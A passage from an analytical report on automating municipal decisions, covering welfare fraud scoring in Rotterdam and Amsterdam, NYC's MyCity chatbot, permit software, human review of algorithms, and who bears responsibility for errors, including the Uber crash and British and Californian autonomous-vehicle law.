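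Ethnicity can affect a score even if it isn't an input, because language skills partly stand in for it. Higher scores for women don't prove an error, since women might have been overpaid more often, but past investigations can't establish that unless the city knows how investigators chose their cases. Using caseworkers' impressions is harder to defend, because a shy woman can do very little about a note that she seemed shy, especially if she never sees it.

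The reporters tested the model only as the city had used it, but Amsterdam's experiment shows how a corrected version would have performed.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair version

Amsterdam tried to avoid such failures. Its Smart Check model assessed new applications for social assistance, not existing recipients. According to the city's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, Overheid.nl, the model used 15 data points, compared with Rotterdam's 315, and an employee checked the result. The city had also analysed the model for bias against sensitive groups.

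The model learned which applications had "required further investigation". This is a weaker target than fraud, because a caseworker might investigate an application over a missing rent contract or a long-held suspicion of self-employed people.

The city's first tests showed bias. *Amsterdam's AI Welfare Dream Just Became a Nightmare*, a commentator's blog post on The Digital Speaker, reports that the model wrongly singled out migrants and men. The developers corrected this by reweighting the training data. If the old files contain too many migrants whom investigators checked without good reason, giving those files less weight makes the model less likely to copy the pattern.

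In 2023 the city tried the revised model on live applications. Some bias remained, including against women, according to the Rainforest Journalism Fund, and the blog post adds that the model was now also biased against Dutch nationals. Reporters from Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw later examined the system. The pilot showed that it was still neither fair nor effective, according to the Pulitzer Center's summary of their findings, and the city scrapped it.

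Small numbers may explain part of the reversal. If a pilot wrongly flags 12 women and 8 men from equally sized groups, the gap could easily be due to chance. Applicants in 2023 may also have differed from the people in the old files. But neither explanation would have helped Amsterdam much, because a city has to use a model on the people who apply.

A deeper difficulty is that a model can be fair in one sense and unfair in another. Suppose two groups each submit 1,000 applications, and 20% of the first group's and 10% of the second's need investigation. In both groups, the model catches half of the applications that need investigation and wrongly flags 10% of the rest.

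| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applications that need investigation | 200 | 100 |
| Correctly flagged | 100 | 50 |
| Wrongly flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Share of flags that are right | 56% | 36% |

An innocent applicant has the same 10% risk of being flagged in either group, which seems fair, but a flag on someone in group B is much more likely to be wrong. The developers could make flags equally reliable across the groups by flagging innocent people in each group at different rates. They can't equalise every measure of error unless both groups need investigation equally often or the model makes no mistakes. A council should decide which unfairness to accept.

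Amsterdam's pilot shows that a careful city with plenty of money and advice could fail at fair fraud scoring, and that tests on old data had not revealed the problem. One model in one city can't prove that fair fraud scoring is impossible, though the pilot is sometimes cited as proof. The city deserves credit for running a live pilot and stopping when the results were poor.

### Software that informs and software that checks plans

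New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions, using Microsoft's AI service. The chatbot had no power to make decisions. In March 2024 the news site The Markup reported that its answers included advice that employers could take a share of their workers' tips, landlords could turn away tenants with housing vouchers, and shops could refuse cash, all of which are illegal in New York.

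These examples weren't a representative sample, so they don't give an error rate. But a shop owner who followed the chatbot's advice would have broken the law on the city's word. Mayor Eric Adams kept the chatbot running with stronger warnings. His successor, Zohran Mamdani, said in January 2026 that he intended to shut it down, calling it practically unusable and citing a cost of about half a million dollars. A page of plain answers written by the city's lawyers would have been more useful.

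#### Building permits

Permit offices have better evidence, at least for simple projects. The US government's National Renewable Energy Laboratory developed SolarAPP+, a program that handles permits for rooftop solar panels. An installer enters the design and equipment, and the program checks them against building and electrical codes and immediately approves designs that pass. Participating cities delegate the approval decision to the program, since no official reads the plans first, but an inspector still visits the house after installation.

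The laboratory's review of 2022 projects found that those approved through the software passed inspection about 13 working days sooner than projects with ordinary permits, and failed inspections no more often. The laboratory was evaluating its own product, and the program accepts only fairly standard designs, which would probably have had fewer problems anyway. Still, the result is reassuring because the inspectors had nothing to gain from making the software look good.

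Permits for larger buildings are harder to automate. After the Los Angeles fires of January 2025, California arranged for the city and county to use Archistar's eCheck, which compares building plans with local codes and reports likely problems. A supporter of the project predicted that it could cut the process from weeks or months to hours or days. City staff still approve the plans, so the software mainly helps architects fix mistakes before submitting their plans.

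Speeding up one check may barely shorten the wait for a permit. If an application spends two days in plan review and six weeks waiting for the fire department, software that cuts the review to ten minutes saves two days out of 44. Before buying such a tool, a city should follow fifty applications through the office and note where each one waited. It should also have experienced reviewers check a sample of the plans that the software passed, because complaints will reveal only wrongful refusals.

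### AI agents, ministers and mayors

The United Arab Emirates has announced the broadest plans. Its federal government has a programme to bring AI agents into public services, using software that works autonomously through a series of steps towards a goal. In January 2025, the emirate of Abu Dhabi published a strategy to automate all government processes by 2027, with more than 200 AI systems and a budget of 13 billion dirhams (about US$3.5 billion).

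"All processes" could include steps that involve no decision. Suppose a licence involves ten steps, and software handles nine of them, from checking the applicant's identity to sending the receipt, while an official decides whether to grant it. A government could accurately report 90% automation without having handed any decisions to software.

Abu Dhabi launched its best-known agent in October 2025 and called it an "AI public servant". It handles recurring tasks, such as renewing a licence or paying a bill, for residents who have switched it on. It is more like a standing order at a bank than a civil servant, because it acts for the resident and mostly repeats what she has already chosen. Whether a city has handed a public decision to software depends on whether the software can refuse someone, and under which law.

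The United Arab Emirates' cabinet was due to get an AI system as an advisory member from January 2026. The system would have no vote, so ministers would still hold all the legal power.

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, presented a digital assistant called Diella as the minister responsible for public procurement and promised that tenders would become free of corruption. The presidential decree that followed made Rama responsible for creating and running the virtual minister, so Diella held no legal office of its own. Swedish municipalities may not delegate procurement to software at all, and events in Albania suggest a reason for caution, since people who control the software and its data can still be corrupt. In December 2025 a court put the director and deputy director of the agency that had developed Diella under house arrest on suspicion of rigging tenders, though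 the case isn't about Diella's decisions.

AI "mayors" have had even less power. In 2018 Michihito Matsuda ran for mayor of Tama, a city in western Tokyo, promising to let AI set policy, and lost. Victor Miller ran a similar campaign in Cheyenne, Wyoming, in 2024 with a chatbot called VIC, and got 327 votes. If either had won, a human would have held the office and signed the decisions, and his promise to obey a program would have been no more binding than any other campaign promise.

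### Matching decisions to software

Speed is the most reliable argument for automating municipal decisions. A person waiting for social assistance may have no money for food, so an answer within a minute is much better than one after two days. Software also applies the same rule to everyone, so the outcome depends less on which official handles the case.

The argument that automation reduces bribery is good but limited. A clerk who can leave a file at the bottom of the pile can demand a bribe to move it to the top, and software that issues permits immediately removes that opportunity. But someone can still bribe the inspector who enters the measurements or the official who writes the rules. One corrupt change to the rules could be worth far more than a hundred small bribes, though it would leave a trace if the city kept every version of the code.

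The strongest counterargument is that applicants may be unable to prove an automated decision wrong. In 2020 Gothenburg, Sweden, used an algorithm to assign children to schools. The rule seemed ideal to automate because distance is a number. But the algorithm measured distance in a straight line, ignoring the river that runs through the city, and assigned many children to schools a long journey away. Charlotta Kronblad, a researcher who has a chapter on the miscoded algorithm in FEPS's *Algorithmic Rule* (2025), sued the city and lost because the court expected her to show what was wrong with a system she couldn't inspect.

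Each family saw only its own letter, so a parent could tell that her son's journey was absurd but not that the same mistake had affected hundreds of others. German law deals with part of this problem by requiring authorities that automate decisions to consider relevant facts from the applicant that the automatic procedure would miss. A form needs an open box for such facts, and a person has to read the answers.

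Cities can avoid much of the harm by letting software approve applications but not refuse them. The table shows how this rule applies to several kinds of decision.

| Decision | What it depends on | Suitable role for software |
|---|---|---|
| Resident's parking permit | A few facts on record | Approve, and pass likely refusals to a clerk |
| Monthly renewal of a benefit | Whether circumstances have changed | Renew the same payment, and pass on any cut |
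| Standard rooftop solar panels | A published code | Approve before an inspector's visit |
| Hardship grant | Judgement about one household | Collect documents and find similar past cases |
| Choice of whom to investigate for fraud | An uncertain prediction | Advise at most, after a live test against random selection |
| Public contract | Weighing competing bids | Check that bids are complete |
| Goals and budget of a service | Political priorities | Supply figures to the council |

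Letting software approve applications, but not deny them, can save enough time for clerks to spend longer on the rest. Suppose a city receives 1,000 permit applications a month and clerks spend 20 minutes on each, or about 333 hours in total. If software approves the 700 easy ones, the clerks can spend 40 minutes on each of the other 300 and still need only 200 hours.

This arrangement costs money if the software approves people it shouldn't, so it suits a €60 parking permit better than a €60,000 grant. A newcomer with foreign documents or a woman who has just left her husband is more likely to fall outside the standard pattern, and may wait longer than before if the city spends the 133 hours it has saved on other things. The city should publish separate waiting times for standard and unusual cases, as well as the average.

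## Choosing how much control people keep

When software approves the easy applications and passes the rest to a clerk, the city expects the clerk to catch the software's mistakes. The clerk may do that, but may also agree with nearly everything the software suggests, or change decisions that were right. All three cases count as having a "human in the loop", so a city has to find out how its reviewers affect decisions.

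### Six forms of control

Suppose a city's software makes 10,000 decisions a year about grants for adapting homes. The table shows six ways to keep people involved in those decisions, using invented workload figures.

| Form of control | What people do | Workload | Hours a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval of every case | Confirm or change each decision before it takes effect | 10,000 cases × 20 minutes | 3,333 |
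| Review of flagged cases | Check the cases that the software marks as doubtful | 1,000 cases × 20 minutes | 333 |
| Random audit | Redo a random sample from scratch | 300 cases × 40 minutes | 200 |
| Front-line override | Change the result for an applicant they deal with, and write down why | 500 cases × 15 minutes | 125 |
| Referral to a central body | Decide, as a panel of three, the cases that staff send in | 200 cases × 30 minutes × 3 people | 300 |
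| Emergency stop | Stay on duty, ready to halt the system | 24 hours × 365 days | 8,760 |

If a full-time employee works 1,600 hours a year, approving every case would take two employees, and every applicant would have to wait for one of them. Spending one minute per case would cut the work to 167 hours, but nobody can check a grant application in a minute, so the approval would be a formality.

Having people review only the cases that the software flags as uncertain costs a tenth as much as having them approve every case. But reviewers then miss the cases that the software gets wrong without flagging them, such as those of people with a rare illness that its questions don't cover.

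A random audit corrects very few wrong decisions. If the software gets 8% of cases wrong, staff who redo 300 files will find about 24 of the year's 800 errors. That count could vary by chance from about 14 to 34, so the city would learn that the error rate is probably between 5% and 11%. But an audit is the only one of the six options that measures errors nobody suspected.

An override takes little extra time when a worker already visits the applicant, though the hours in the table may be too low. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (2023) describes caseworkers who, though short of time, had to do extra "repair work" on procedures an algorithm had disrupted. A simpler tool in the same study led to better outcomes, but only after the agency invested heavily in the conditions for using it properly.

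A central body makes unusual decisions more consistent because the same few people see them all. But applicants have to wait for its next meeting, and its members know them only from a file.

An emergency stop costs money to staff even if no one ever uses it. Covering every hour of the year takes five or six employees, unless an existing control room can take on the duty. The city also needs people who can do the system's work by hand while it is off.

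### When review does more good than harm

Suppose a system makes 1,000 decisions and gets 80 wrong. Reviewers check all of them and correct half of the errors, or 40. They also wrongly change 3% of the 920 correct decisions, or about 28. Errors drop from 80 to 68. If each review takes 20 minutes, the city spends about 28 hours of work on each of the 12 errors it avoids.

The gain disappears once reviewers wrongly change 40 decisions, or about 4.3% of the 920. In general, if the system's error rate is *e* and reviewers correct a share *c* of its errors, review helps only while they wrongly change less than this share of the correct decisions:

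c × e ÷ (1 − e)

If reviewers correct half of a system's errors, there is a limit to the share of correct decisions they can wrongly overturn before they add more errors than they remove. That limit is 12.5% for a system that errs in 20% of cases, but only about 1% for a system that errs in 2%, so reviewers who improve a poor system can make a good one worse.

A city rarely knows these rates, but it can check whether more than half of the reviewers' changes are right. If they are, review reduces errors. In the example, 40 of the 68 changes (59%) were right. To estimate this share, a city can ask experienced staff to decide a hundred overridden cases afresh, without telling them which answer came from the software.

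Human review helps much more when it is targeted at the decisions most likely to be wrong. Suppose the software flags 200 of the 1,000 cases, and these include 60 of the 80 errors. The same reviewers would correct 30 errors and wrongly change about 4 of the 140 correct decisions. The net gain would rise to 26, with only a fifth as many cases to review. If the flags were no better than chance, the 200 cases would include only about 16 errors, and the net gain would be two or three.

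This arithmetic treats all errors as equally bad. A city that considers a wrongful refusal worse than a wrongful grant might accept more errors in total if fewer of them were wrongful refusals.

### Policies that assume people will catch mistakes

Many governments rely on human review without knowing whether it works. Green (2021) surveyed 41 documents, mostly laws and bills, in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*. Twenty restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the European Union's data protection regulation does. Fourteen emphasise that officials keep their discretion. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, but none defines it precisely.

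An agency can get around a rule against "solely" automated decisions by having someone click a button to approve each one. Some laws also let people ask for a human review, but they have to know about this right and use it after the decision has hurt them.

Green's main objection is that people are bad at the job these policies give them. Psychologists call it *automation bias* when people defer to a system and check less carefully. It can lead someone to miss a problem because no alert sounded, or to follow wrong advice despite evidence against it. In London, police officers judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as the matches actually were. But US judges often reject a risk tool's advice to release a defendant, and Green argues that these overrides usually do harm.

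He concludes that human oversight gives a false sense of security and makes faulty algorithms look acceptable. He would require an agency to justify its use of an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the proposed oversight works, and to win public approval before starting. That is sensible, but his survey of the evidence doesn't pool results to estimate how often reviewers fail, and he acknowledges a case in which staff caught many errors.

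The public administration researchers Saar Alon-Barkat and Madalina Busuioc tested for automation bias in three Dutch experiments published in 2023. Participants read a prediction of a teacher's performance that conflicted with other evidence. Some believed an algorithm had made the prediction, and others believed a human expert had. Participants followed the algorithm no more readily than the expert, whether they were members of the public (605 people in the first experiment and 904 in the second) or civil servants (1,345 in the third).

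The second experiment did find *selective adherence*, which means following advice more readily when it fits a stereotype. Participants were more likely to accept a prediction of poor performance, regardless of its source, if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority. The civil servants didn't show this pattern. The researchers suspect they were wary because of a recent scandal, in which Dutch authorities relied on a discriminatory algorithm and wrongly accused parents of childcare benefit fraud. Their caution might fade over time if the scandal was the cause.

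These experiments don't show that officials catch errors, since people could trust algorithms and experts equally and trust both too much. Judging a single imaginary teacher is also very different from reviewing dozens of real files in a day.

### Child-welfare screeners and wrong scores

The best evidence that staff can catch errors comes from an accident in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh. Workers on its child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. Since August 2016, a program has shown them a risk score from 1 to 20, based on county records. A fault in the database queries turned some records into zeros, so some scores were wrong for a time. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova recalculated the scores and compared them with the scores the workers had seen and the decisions they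 had made.

The workers did use the tool. They still investigated about 45% of reports, but they chose more high-risk cases and fewer low-risk ones than before. The program labelled the riskiest reports "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to drop one. Even so, workers investigated only 66% of the reports with this label, and 57% of those that the program had labelled by mistake.

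They were much better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose true score was higher and about 30% of the others. The social workers who then visited the families offered services in more than half of the underestimated cases and in 15% of the others, which suggests that the hotline workers were right to worry.

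Workers had more trouble with scores that were too high. They made clear corrections only at the top of the scale, and they still investigated more than half of the families the program had wrongly labelled "mandatory". The study also can't show how often workers overrode a correct score and made a worse decision, so nobody can use its numbers in the formula above.

Workers also narrowed the racial gap in investigations from 18 percentage points to 7. GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions* (2022), a summary by the researchers, reports that the program alone would have sent investigators to 68% of Black children and 50% of white children. The workers, who could see the program's scores, sent them to 50% and 43%. The figures don't show whether the children the workers left out were safe.

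In a newer study, workers hardly used the scores. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analysed transcripts of team meetings about 207 reports in Douglas County, Colorado. The county had randomly chosen which teams could see a score. Teams ignored scores in the middle of the range, and when a score differed from their own judgment, they said it put too much weight on a family's past. The researchers found only two cases where a high score changed a decision.

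If teams ignore the scores, the county pays for software that has almost no effect. But the teams may have had good reason to ignore them. Even at the top score of 20, only 35% of children went into out-of-home care within two years, so a team that disagreed with a high score would often have been right.

### Judges who override a risk tool

The strongest evidence against overrides comes from *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), which examines bail decisions by 62 judges in 37,855 cases in a large, unnamed US city between 2016 and 2020. A program predicted whether each defendant would miss a court date or be arrested again, and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode its recommendation in 18% of all cases, and in more than half of those where it recommended detention.

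A judge might override the program because she thinks it is too harsh in general, so the researchers removed the effect of leniency by comparing each judge with the program at her own release rate. Suppose she releases 80 of 100 defendants and 16 of them (20%) break the rules. If only 14 of the 80 defendants with the lowest scores (17.5%) would have broken the rules, her choices added 2.5 percentage points to the rate of violations.

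The judge would have detained some of the 80 defendants the program would release, so nobody knows how those defendants would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and other judges released defendants with similar scores. The researchers measured how misconduct rose as judges released more of these defendants, then extended the trend to estimate how much there would have been if a judge had released them all.

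On average, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. About 90% of judges did worse than the program would have, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% made overrides no better than random ones. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, so they don't depend on whom the police chose to arrest again.

A city that wanted to let only the best judges override the system could not reliably identify them, because the estimates for individual judges are too imprecise. The good judges had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

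### Reviewing a language model's work

A language model produces fluent explanations, which may make its errors harder to notice than a wrong number. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) argues that such explanations make advice more credible, and cites earlier research showing that people skip independent checks most often when they have a lot to think about.

*Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias* (2025) reports an experiment that 1,364 people completed. On their own, participants were slightly overconfident: they got about 63% of questions right and were about 68% confident. Seeing a language model's answer made them more accurate but more than doubled their overconfidence. A city clerk who sees a model's answer before deciding might likewise make fewer mistakes but be less willing to reopen a file.

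Adding a second model as the reviewer doesn't remove the problem. *Grounded but Not Immune* (2026) found that a false claim from an earlier check could change a reviewing model's verdict even when the model could inspect the evidence. None of these studies covered officials deciding real cases with a language model, so a city that buys one will have to measure how its own staff decide with it.

### Why the results differ

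The Allegheny workers had information the program lacked. They heard the caller and could open the county's records to see a history the program had read as zero. The bail judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing. It contained some facts the bail program didn't use, such as signs of mental illness, but the judges differed widely in how they used them. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, drug use and money, and the worse ones to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges also detained more low-risk defendants after another defendant was arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

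The kind of error matters just as much. A worker can check a wrong input against the file but can't look up whether a defendant will come to court next month. People may be good at noticing that a score rests on false facts but poor at improving a forecast based on true ones. That would explain much of the contrast between the two studies, although no one has tested both kinds of error on the same staff.

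Time probably contributed too. Bail hearings usually lasted less than five minutes, whereas the hotline workers had time to inspect the records, which De-Arteaga and colleagues think helped. They also point to training, because these workers had learned to screen calls before the program existed. Someone who joined later might never learn to judge a case without a score.

Fear of blame can push officials in either direction. Judges in Kentucky already received risk predictions when the state added bail recommendations. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations changed the judges' decisions although the predictions stayed the same. The economist Albright compared cases with and without the recommendations and found that a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30–40% more common in borderline cases. This fits the idea that following a recommendation partly protects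 a judge from blame if the defendant commits a crime.

More public attention doesn't necessarily improve decisions about when to override a system. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that judges facing re-election followed advice to detain much more often just before the vote, then went back to normal, with little change in misconduct. A city that wants honest overrides should ask staff for a written reason when they disagree with the system and in a sample of cases where they agree, because agreeing is always less work if only disagreement needs a reason.

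### Systems too fast to supervise

An engineer can't stop a flood barrier from closing if the picture arrives after it has shut, and some systems leave even less time. A car at 50 km/h covers about 14 metres a second, so it travels about 42 metres if a person needs three seconds to notice a problem and send a command.

People have to control such a system by setting limits beforehand and deciding what it does when it stops. Traffic signals have worked this way for decades. Engineers set the minimum green time and the length of the yellow, and an adaptive program can choose timings only within those limits. A separate device monitors the lamps and switches the intersection to flashing signals if it detects green lights in conflicting directions.

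Stopping isn't always safe, so the city has to define a safe stop for each system. A mechanical lift carrying a man should lower him gently rather than leave him in the air. If benefits software fails, the safest response is usually to pay everyone last month's amount.

Office software can also be too fast to supervise. A program might process 10,000 benefit renewals overnight and normally cut about 150 benefits. If a faulty update made it cut 3,000, caseworkers would find out only when people began to phone. The city could set the program to hold all cuts whenever there are more than 300, and to delay every cut by a week. The calculation would be as fast as before, but people would have time to step in before anyone lost money.

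U4SSC's *Guiding principles for artificial intelligence in cities* advises cities to specify when and how people will intervene, and to keep both the right and the capability to switch a system off. A contract can guarantee the right, but a city loses the capability if nobody remembers how to do the work. Green cites research showing that automation can erode people's skills, so a city should practise running the service without the system.

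### Matching the control to the decision

The city should consider speed first because it can rule out every other form of control. If people have time to act, the city should then ask whether it can undo a wrong decision. Staff can correct a parking permit after an audit or a complaint. But an older man who gets too few hours of help may fall and break his hip in the first week, and adding hours later won't undo the injury, so someone should be able to change that decision before it takes effect.

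The reviewer should be someone who knows things about the case that the software doesn't. An assessor who has seen a man struggle with his stairs has a good reason to override the software. Australia's assessors lost the power to do so. If a reviewer sees only the data the software has already used, having them approve every case will probably add little and may do harm. The city would do better to spend the money on audits, or on a phone call to the applicant that gives the reviewer new information.

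High stakes justify spending more on human control, but they don't determine which form of control works. Bail decisions had high stakes, and most judges still made the results worse when they overrode the system.

| Decision | Time to step in | Can the city undo it? | What a reviewer may know | Main control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green time at an intersection | Seconds | Yes, in the next cycle | Very little | Fixed limits, automatic fallback and audits |
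| Closing a flood barrier | Minutes | Partly | Whether a boat is in the way | Emergency stop, with fixed limits in case the link fails |
| Resident's parking permit | Days | Yes | That a record is out of date | Random audit, and review of likely refusals |
| Cut to a monthly benefit | Days, if the city delays it | Partly, but the rent may be late | A change that the form missed | Approval of every cut |
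| Hours of home care | Days | Often not | What the assessor saw in the home | Front-line override with a written reason |
| Home care for someone with a rare illness | Days or weeks | Often not | How the illness usually progresses | Referral to a specialist panel, with extra help meanwhile |

A city can test its reviewers by adding files with known errors to their work and counting how many they catch. Airport security services similarly project images of fake weapons onto X-ray screens. Staff should know that the city runs these tests, and the planted files must never lead to a decision about a real person. If reviewers approve nearly all the planted files, the city should stop counting their approval as a safeguard.

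## Assigning responsibility for errors

Even good reviewers miss some of a system's errors, and the people affected then need someone to put things right. Taking responsibility for an error can mean explaining the decision, correcting it, compensating for the harm, or answering politically for the choice to use the system. An authority can fulfil one of these duties and neglect the rest.

### Four duties and how they fail

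Suppose a council pays an operator to run parking software that a supplier wrote. The software cancels a woman's disabled parking permit because a national database wrongly lists her as dead. She finds out when she gets a €90 fine, and she spends €200 on taxis while trying to get the permit back.

| Duty | What the woman asks for | What she gets |
|---|---|---|
| Explain | The reason for the cancellation | The clerk sees only "not eligible", and the supplier calls its matching rule a trade secret |
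| Correct | Her permit | The clerk restores it, and the software cancels it again the next night |
| Compensate | €290 | The council refers her to the operator, which refers her to the supplier |
| Answer politically | An assurance that it won't happen again | The councillor says that the previous council signed the contract |

The clerk who says they can't see the reason for a decision and the councillor who says they didn't sign the contract may both be telling the truth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that responsibility is harder to assign when people and technology share a task and affect each other's part in it.

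The council could deal with this without anyone having to settle who was morally at fault. It could accept all four duties towards the woman and recover its costs from the companies afterwards. It would then need a contract that requires the supplier to give reasons for any decision within a few days, and staff who can block a repeated cancellation until someone corrects the national record.

### The responsibility gap

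Some philosophers think that nobody may be at fault when a machine learns. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they can predict its behaviour.
2. The manufacturer and operator of a learning machine can't, even in principle, predict what it will do.
3. So neither is morally responsible or liable for the result.

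Society must then either stop using such machines, which Matthias considered unrealistic, or accept a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility can't bridge.

The usual reply is that someone chose to use the system. A council may be unable to predict which applications a learning system will get wrong, but if a test showed a 6% error rate, the council can expect about 600 wrong decisions in the next 10,000 applications. It can set aside money for the people affected and hire staff to hear their appeals. Many legal systems similarly make dog owners pay for bites even though owners can't predict exactly when a dog will bite.

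This reply works well for compensation and correction, which don't require anyone to be blameworthy, but less well for blame. Suppose the supplier honestly reported a 6% error rate, the council checked it, and a later update produced a fault that no reasonable test would have caught. The council should still pay, but it would be odd to say anyone had behaved badly. Matthias may be right that sometimes no one is to blame, though this was also true of some accidents before machines could learn.

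The argument also has little to do with most failures in city and welfare systems so far. Arkansas's care formula and Gothenburg's school algorithm followed rules that people had written. Anyone could have predicted the results by checking a few cases, but the people who were responsible, in the ordinary sense, hadn't done so.

### The moral crumple zone

People can also blame the wrong person for an error. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes cases in which people blame a human operator who had only limited control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside, because the operator takes the blame and this protects the technology's reputation.

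Elish's most recent example was the death of Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018. An Uber test car hit her as she pushed her bicycle across a dark road. Rafaela Vasquez was in the driver's seat, and her job was to watch the road and take over if the software failed.

The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* that the car was travelling at 45 mph and detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. She was then about 110 metres away, and a car at that speed can stop on a dry road in about 60 metres, including the driver's reaction time. The software never correctly classified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake hard in an emergency and relied on the operator, Vasquez, to do so. Vasquez looked up about one second before the crash.

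The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of operators and lack of measures against complacency as contributing factors. It also listed Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing and Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs. The board's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the actions of both the software and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to Transport Topics' *NTSB Slams Uber Self-Driving Car Unit’s Safety Culture*.

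Uber and Vasquez faced very different legal consequences. Uber quickly settled with Herzberg's family, according to the Arizona State Law Journal article *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, while prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in 2020. NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment in pedestrian death* (2023) reports that she received three years of supervised probation and that prosecutors had declined to charge the company. Her lawyer argued that a crash was inevitable once Uber put her in the car without a second employee.

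The case fits Elish's idea only partly. Vasquez had a brake pedal and a clear instruction to watch the road. That gave her more control than the staff had in another of Elish's examples, the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where the control-room instruments gave them wrong information. Prosecutors said Vasquez had been streaming a television show, while her lawyers said she had been looking at a work messaging program. Even on the prosecutors' account, Uber had given one person a dull task that people are known to do badly, and had removed the automatic braking that might have made up for her lapse. She deserved some of the blame, but she was the only one held criminally liable.

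Elish also suggested that human drivers who rear-ended Google's test cars might be taking the blame for the cars' unexpected driving. This suspicion was reasonable at the time, but later data on Waymo's rear-end crashes have weakened it.

Not every accident creates a moral crumple zone. Elish's counterexample is the Therac-25, a radiation machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. By the time the accidents became public, nearly two years after the first overdose, investigators had already traced the fault to the manufacturer. The technician could not have known that anything was wrong. An operator is more likely to be blamed when an accident is sudden, public and on video.

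A city clerk could have only one minute to approve each grant decision and still have her name on every wrong refusal. Before a council assigns someone to catch errors, it should write down how much time she gets, what information she sees, and what she may change. If she misses an error that nobody could have caught under those conditions, the manager who set them should answer for it.

### Who pays when a car injures someone

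Uber and the British company Wayve began selling rides in self-driving cars in London on 3 September 2026. Popa (2026), in *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat*, explains that Transport for London licensed the cars as ordinary private hire vehicles. A licensed driver must therefore be ready to intervene and remains legally responsible for the car even while the software is driving.

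*Who Is Liable When A Robotaxi Crashes In Britain?* (2026), an article by the London law firm Anthony Gold, explains that under a 2018 law the insurer must compensate people injured by a vehicle that was driving itself, even without proof that anyone was negligent. But a vehicle counts as driving itself only if nobody needs to monitor it. Somebody has to monitor these taxis, so a person injured by one might have to prove negligence, and could be worse off than if the car had no driver at all.

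Suppose a car's self-driving software suddenly steers into a cyclist. If the driver had time to brake and didn't, the cyclist can sue for negligence and the driver's insurer will normally pay. If no human could have reacted in time, the driver wasn't negligent, and the cyclist may have to prove that the software was defective. To do that, he would need the car's sensor and software records, which the company holds. Mondaq's *Consultation On The Wider Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) says that claims will depend on data showing whether the system or a person was in control, and that the government has not yet settled many of the details.

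#### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

Britain's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* would move much of the responsibility to companies. It requires every authorised vehicle to have an "authorised self-driving entity", a company with general responsibility for keeping the vehicle safe and legal. If the vehicle does something that would be an offence for a human driver, such as running a red light, the government can fine the company, order it to prevent a repetition, or suspend or withdraw the vehicle's authorisation, all without having to prove what anyone was thinking.

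The minister can also issue a "redress notice", which orders the company to make up for "loss, damage, inconvenience or annoyance" to road users. This is broad enough to cover people stuck behind a stalled taxi. Road users are defined to include public bodies with legal duties on the roads, so a council whose road crew can't get past might qualify too. But the minister decides whether to issue a notice, and an injured person can't insist on one.

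The Act nearly abolishes the moral crumple zone for people in the driver's seat. While an authorised system is driving, the person in that seat commits no offence because of how the car drives. This protection ends if the person receives a request to take over and the time allowed for doing so runs out. It doesn't cover unpaid tolls, or bad parking if the person then chooses to leave the car.

The law also makes it an offence to give false information about a vehicle's safety or to withhold safety information, and the offence is aggravated if someone dies or is seriously injured. Such a rule might have made Cruise's staff more forthcoming about the woman their car had dragged.

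Most of this can't help anyone yet. The official text of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* marks the part that protects people in the driver's seat as not yet in force, and Anthony Gold expects the full set of regulations in late 2027. The permit scheme for driverless passenger services began on 15 May 2026. Simon Lightwood, the responsible minister, had told Parliament in *Automated passenger services permitting scheme* (2026) that safety would be "independently assessed, monitored and enforced". But Digital Policy Alert's *Part 5 (except sections 84 and 89(8)(b) and (10)) and section 93* records that the section on civil sanctions for breaking the scheme's rules didn't start with the rest. This made little difference in early September, because no operator in London had completed the first stage of an application.

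#### California's notices

Police in California used to have no proper way to ticket a car without a driver. Since 1 July 2026, an officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic law has been able to issue a "Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance" to the manufacturer.

Under California DMV's *Notice of Autonomous Vehicle Noncompliance Reporting Requirements* (2026), an officer who issues a notice of noncompliance leaves it in the car, hands it to a company representative or sends it to the company. The manufacturer must pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer thought the car had put someone in danger. According to The Washington Times (2026), the department then investigates and decides what the company has to fix. If the company can't fix it, the department may restrict, suspend or revoke its permit.

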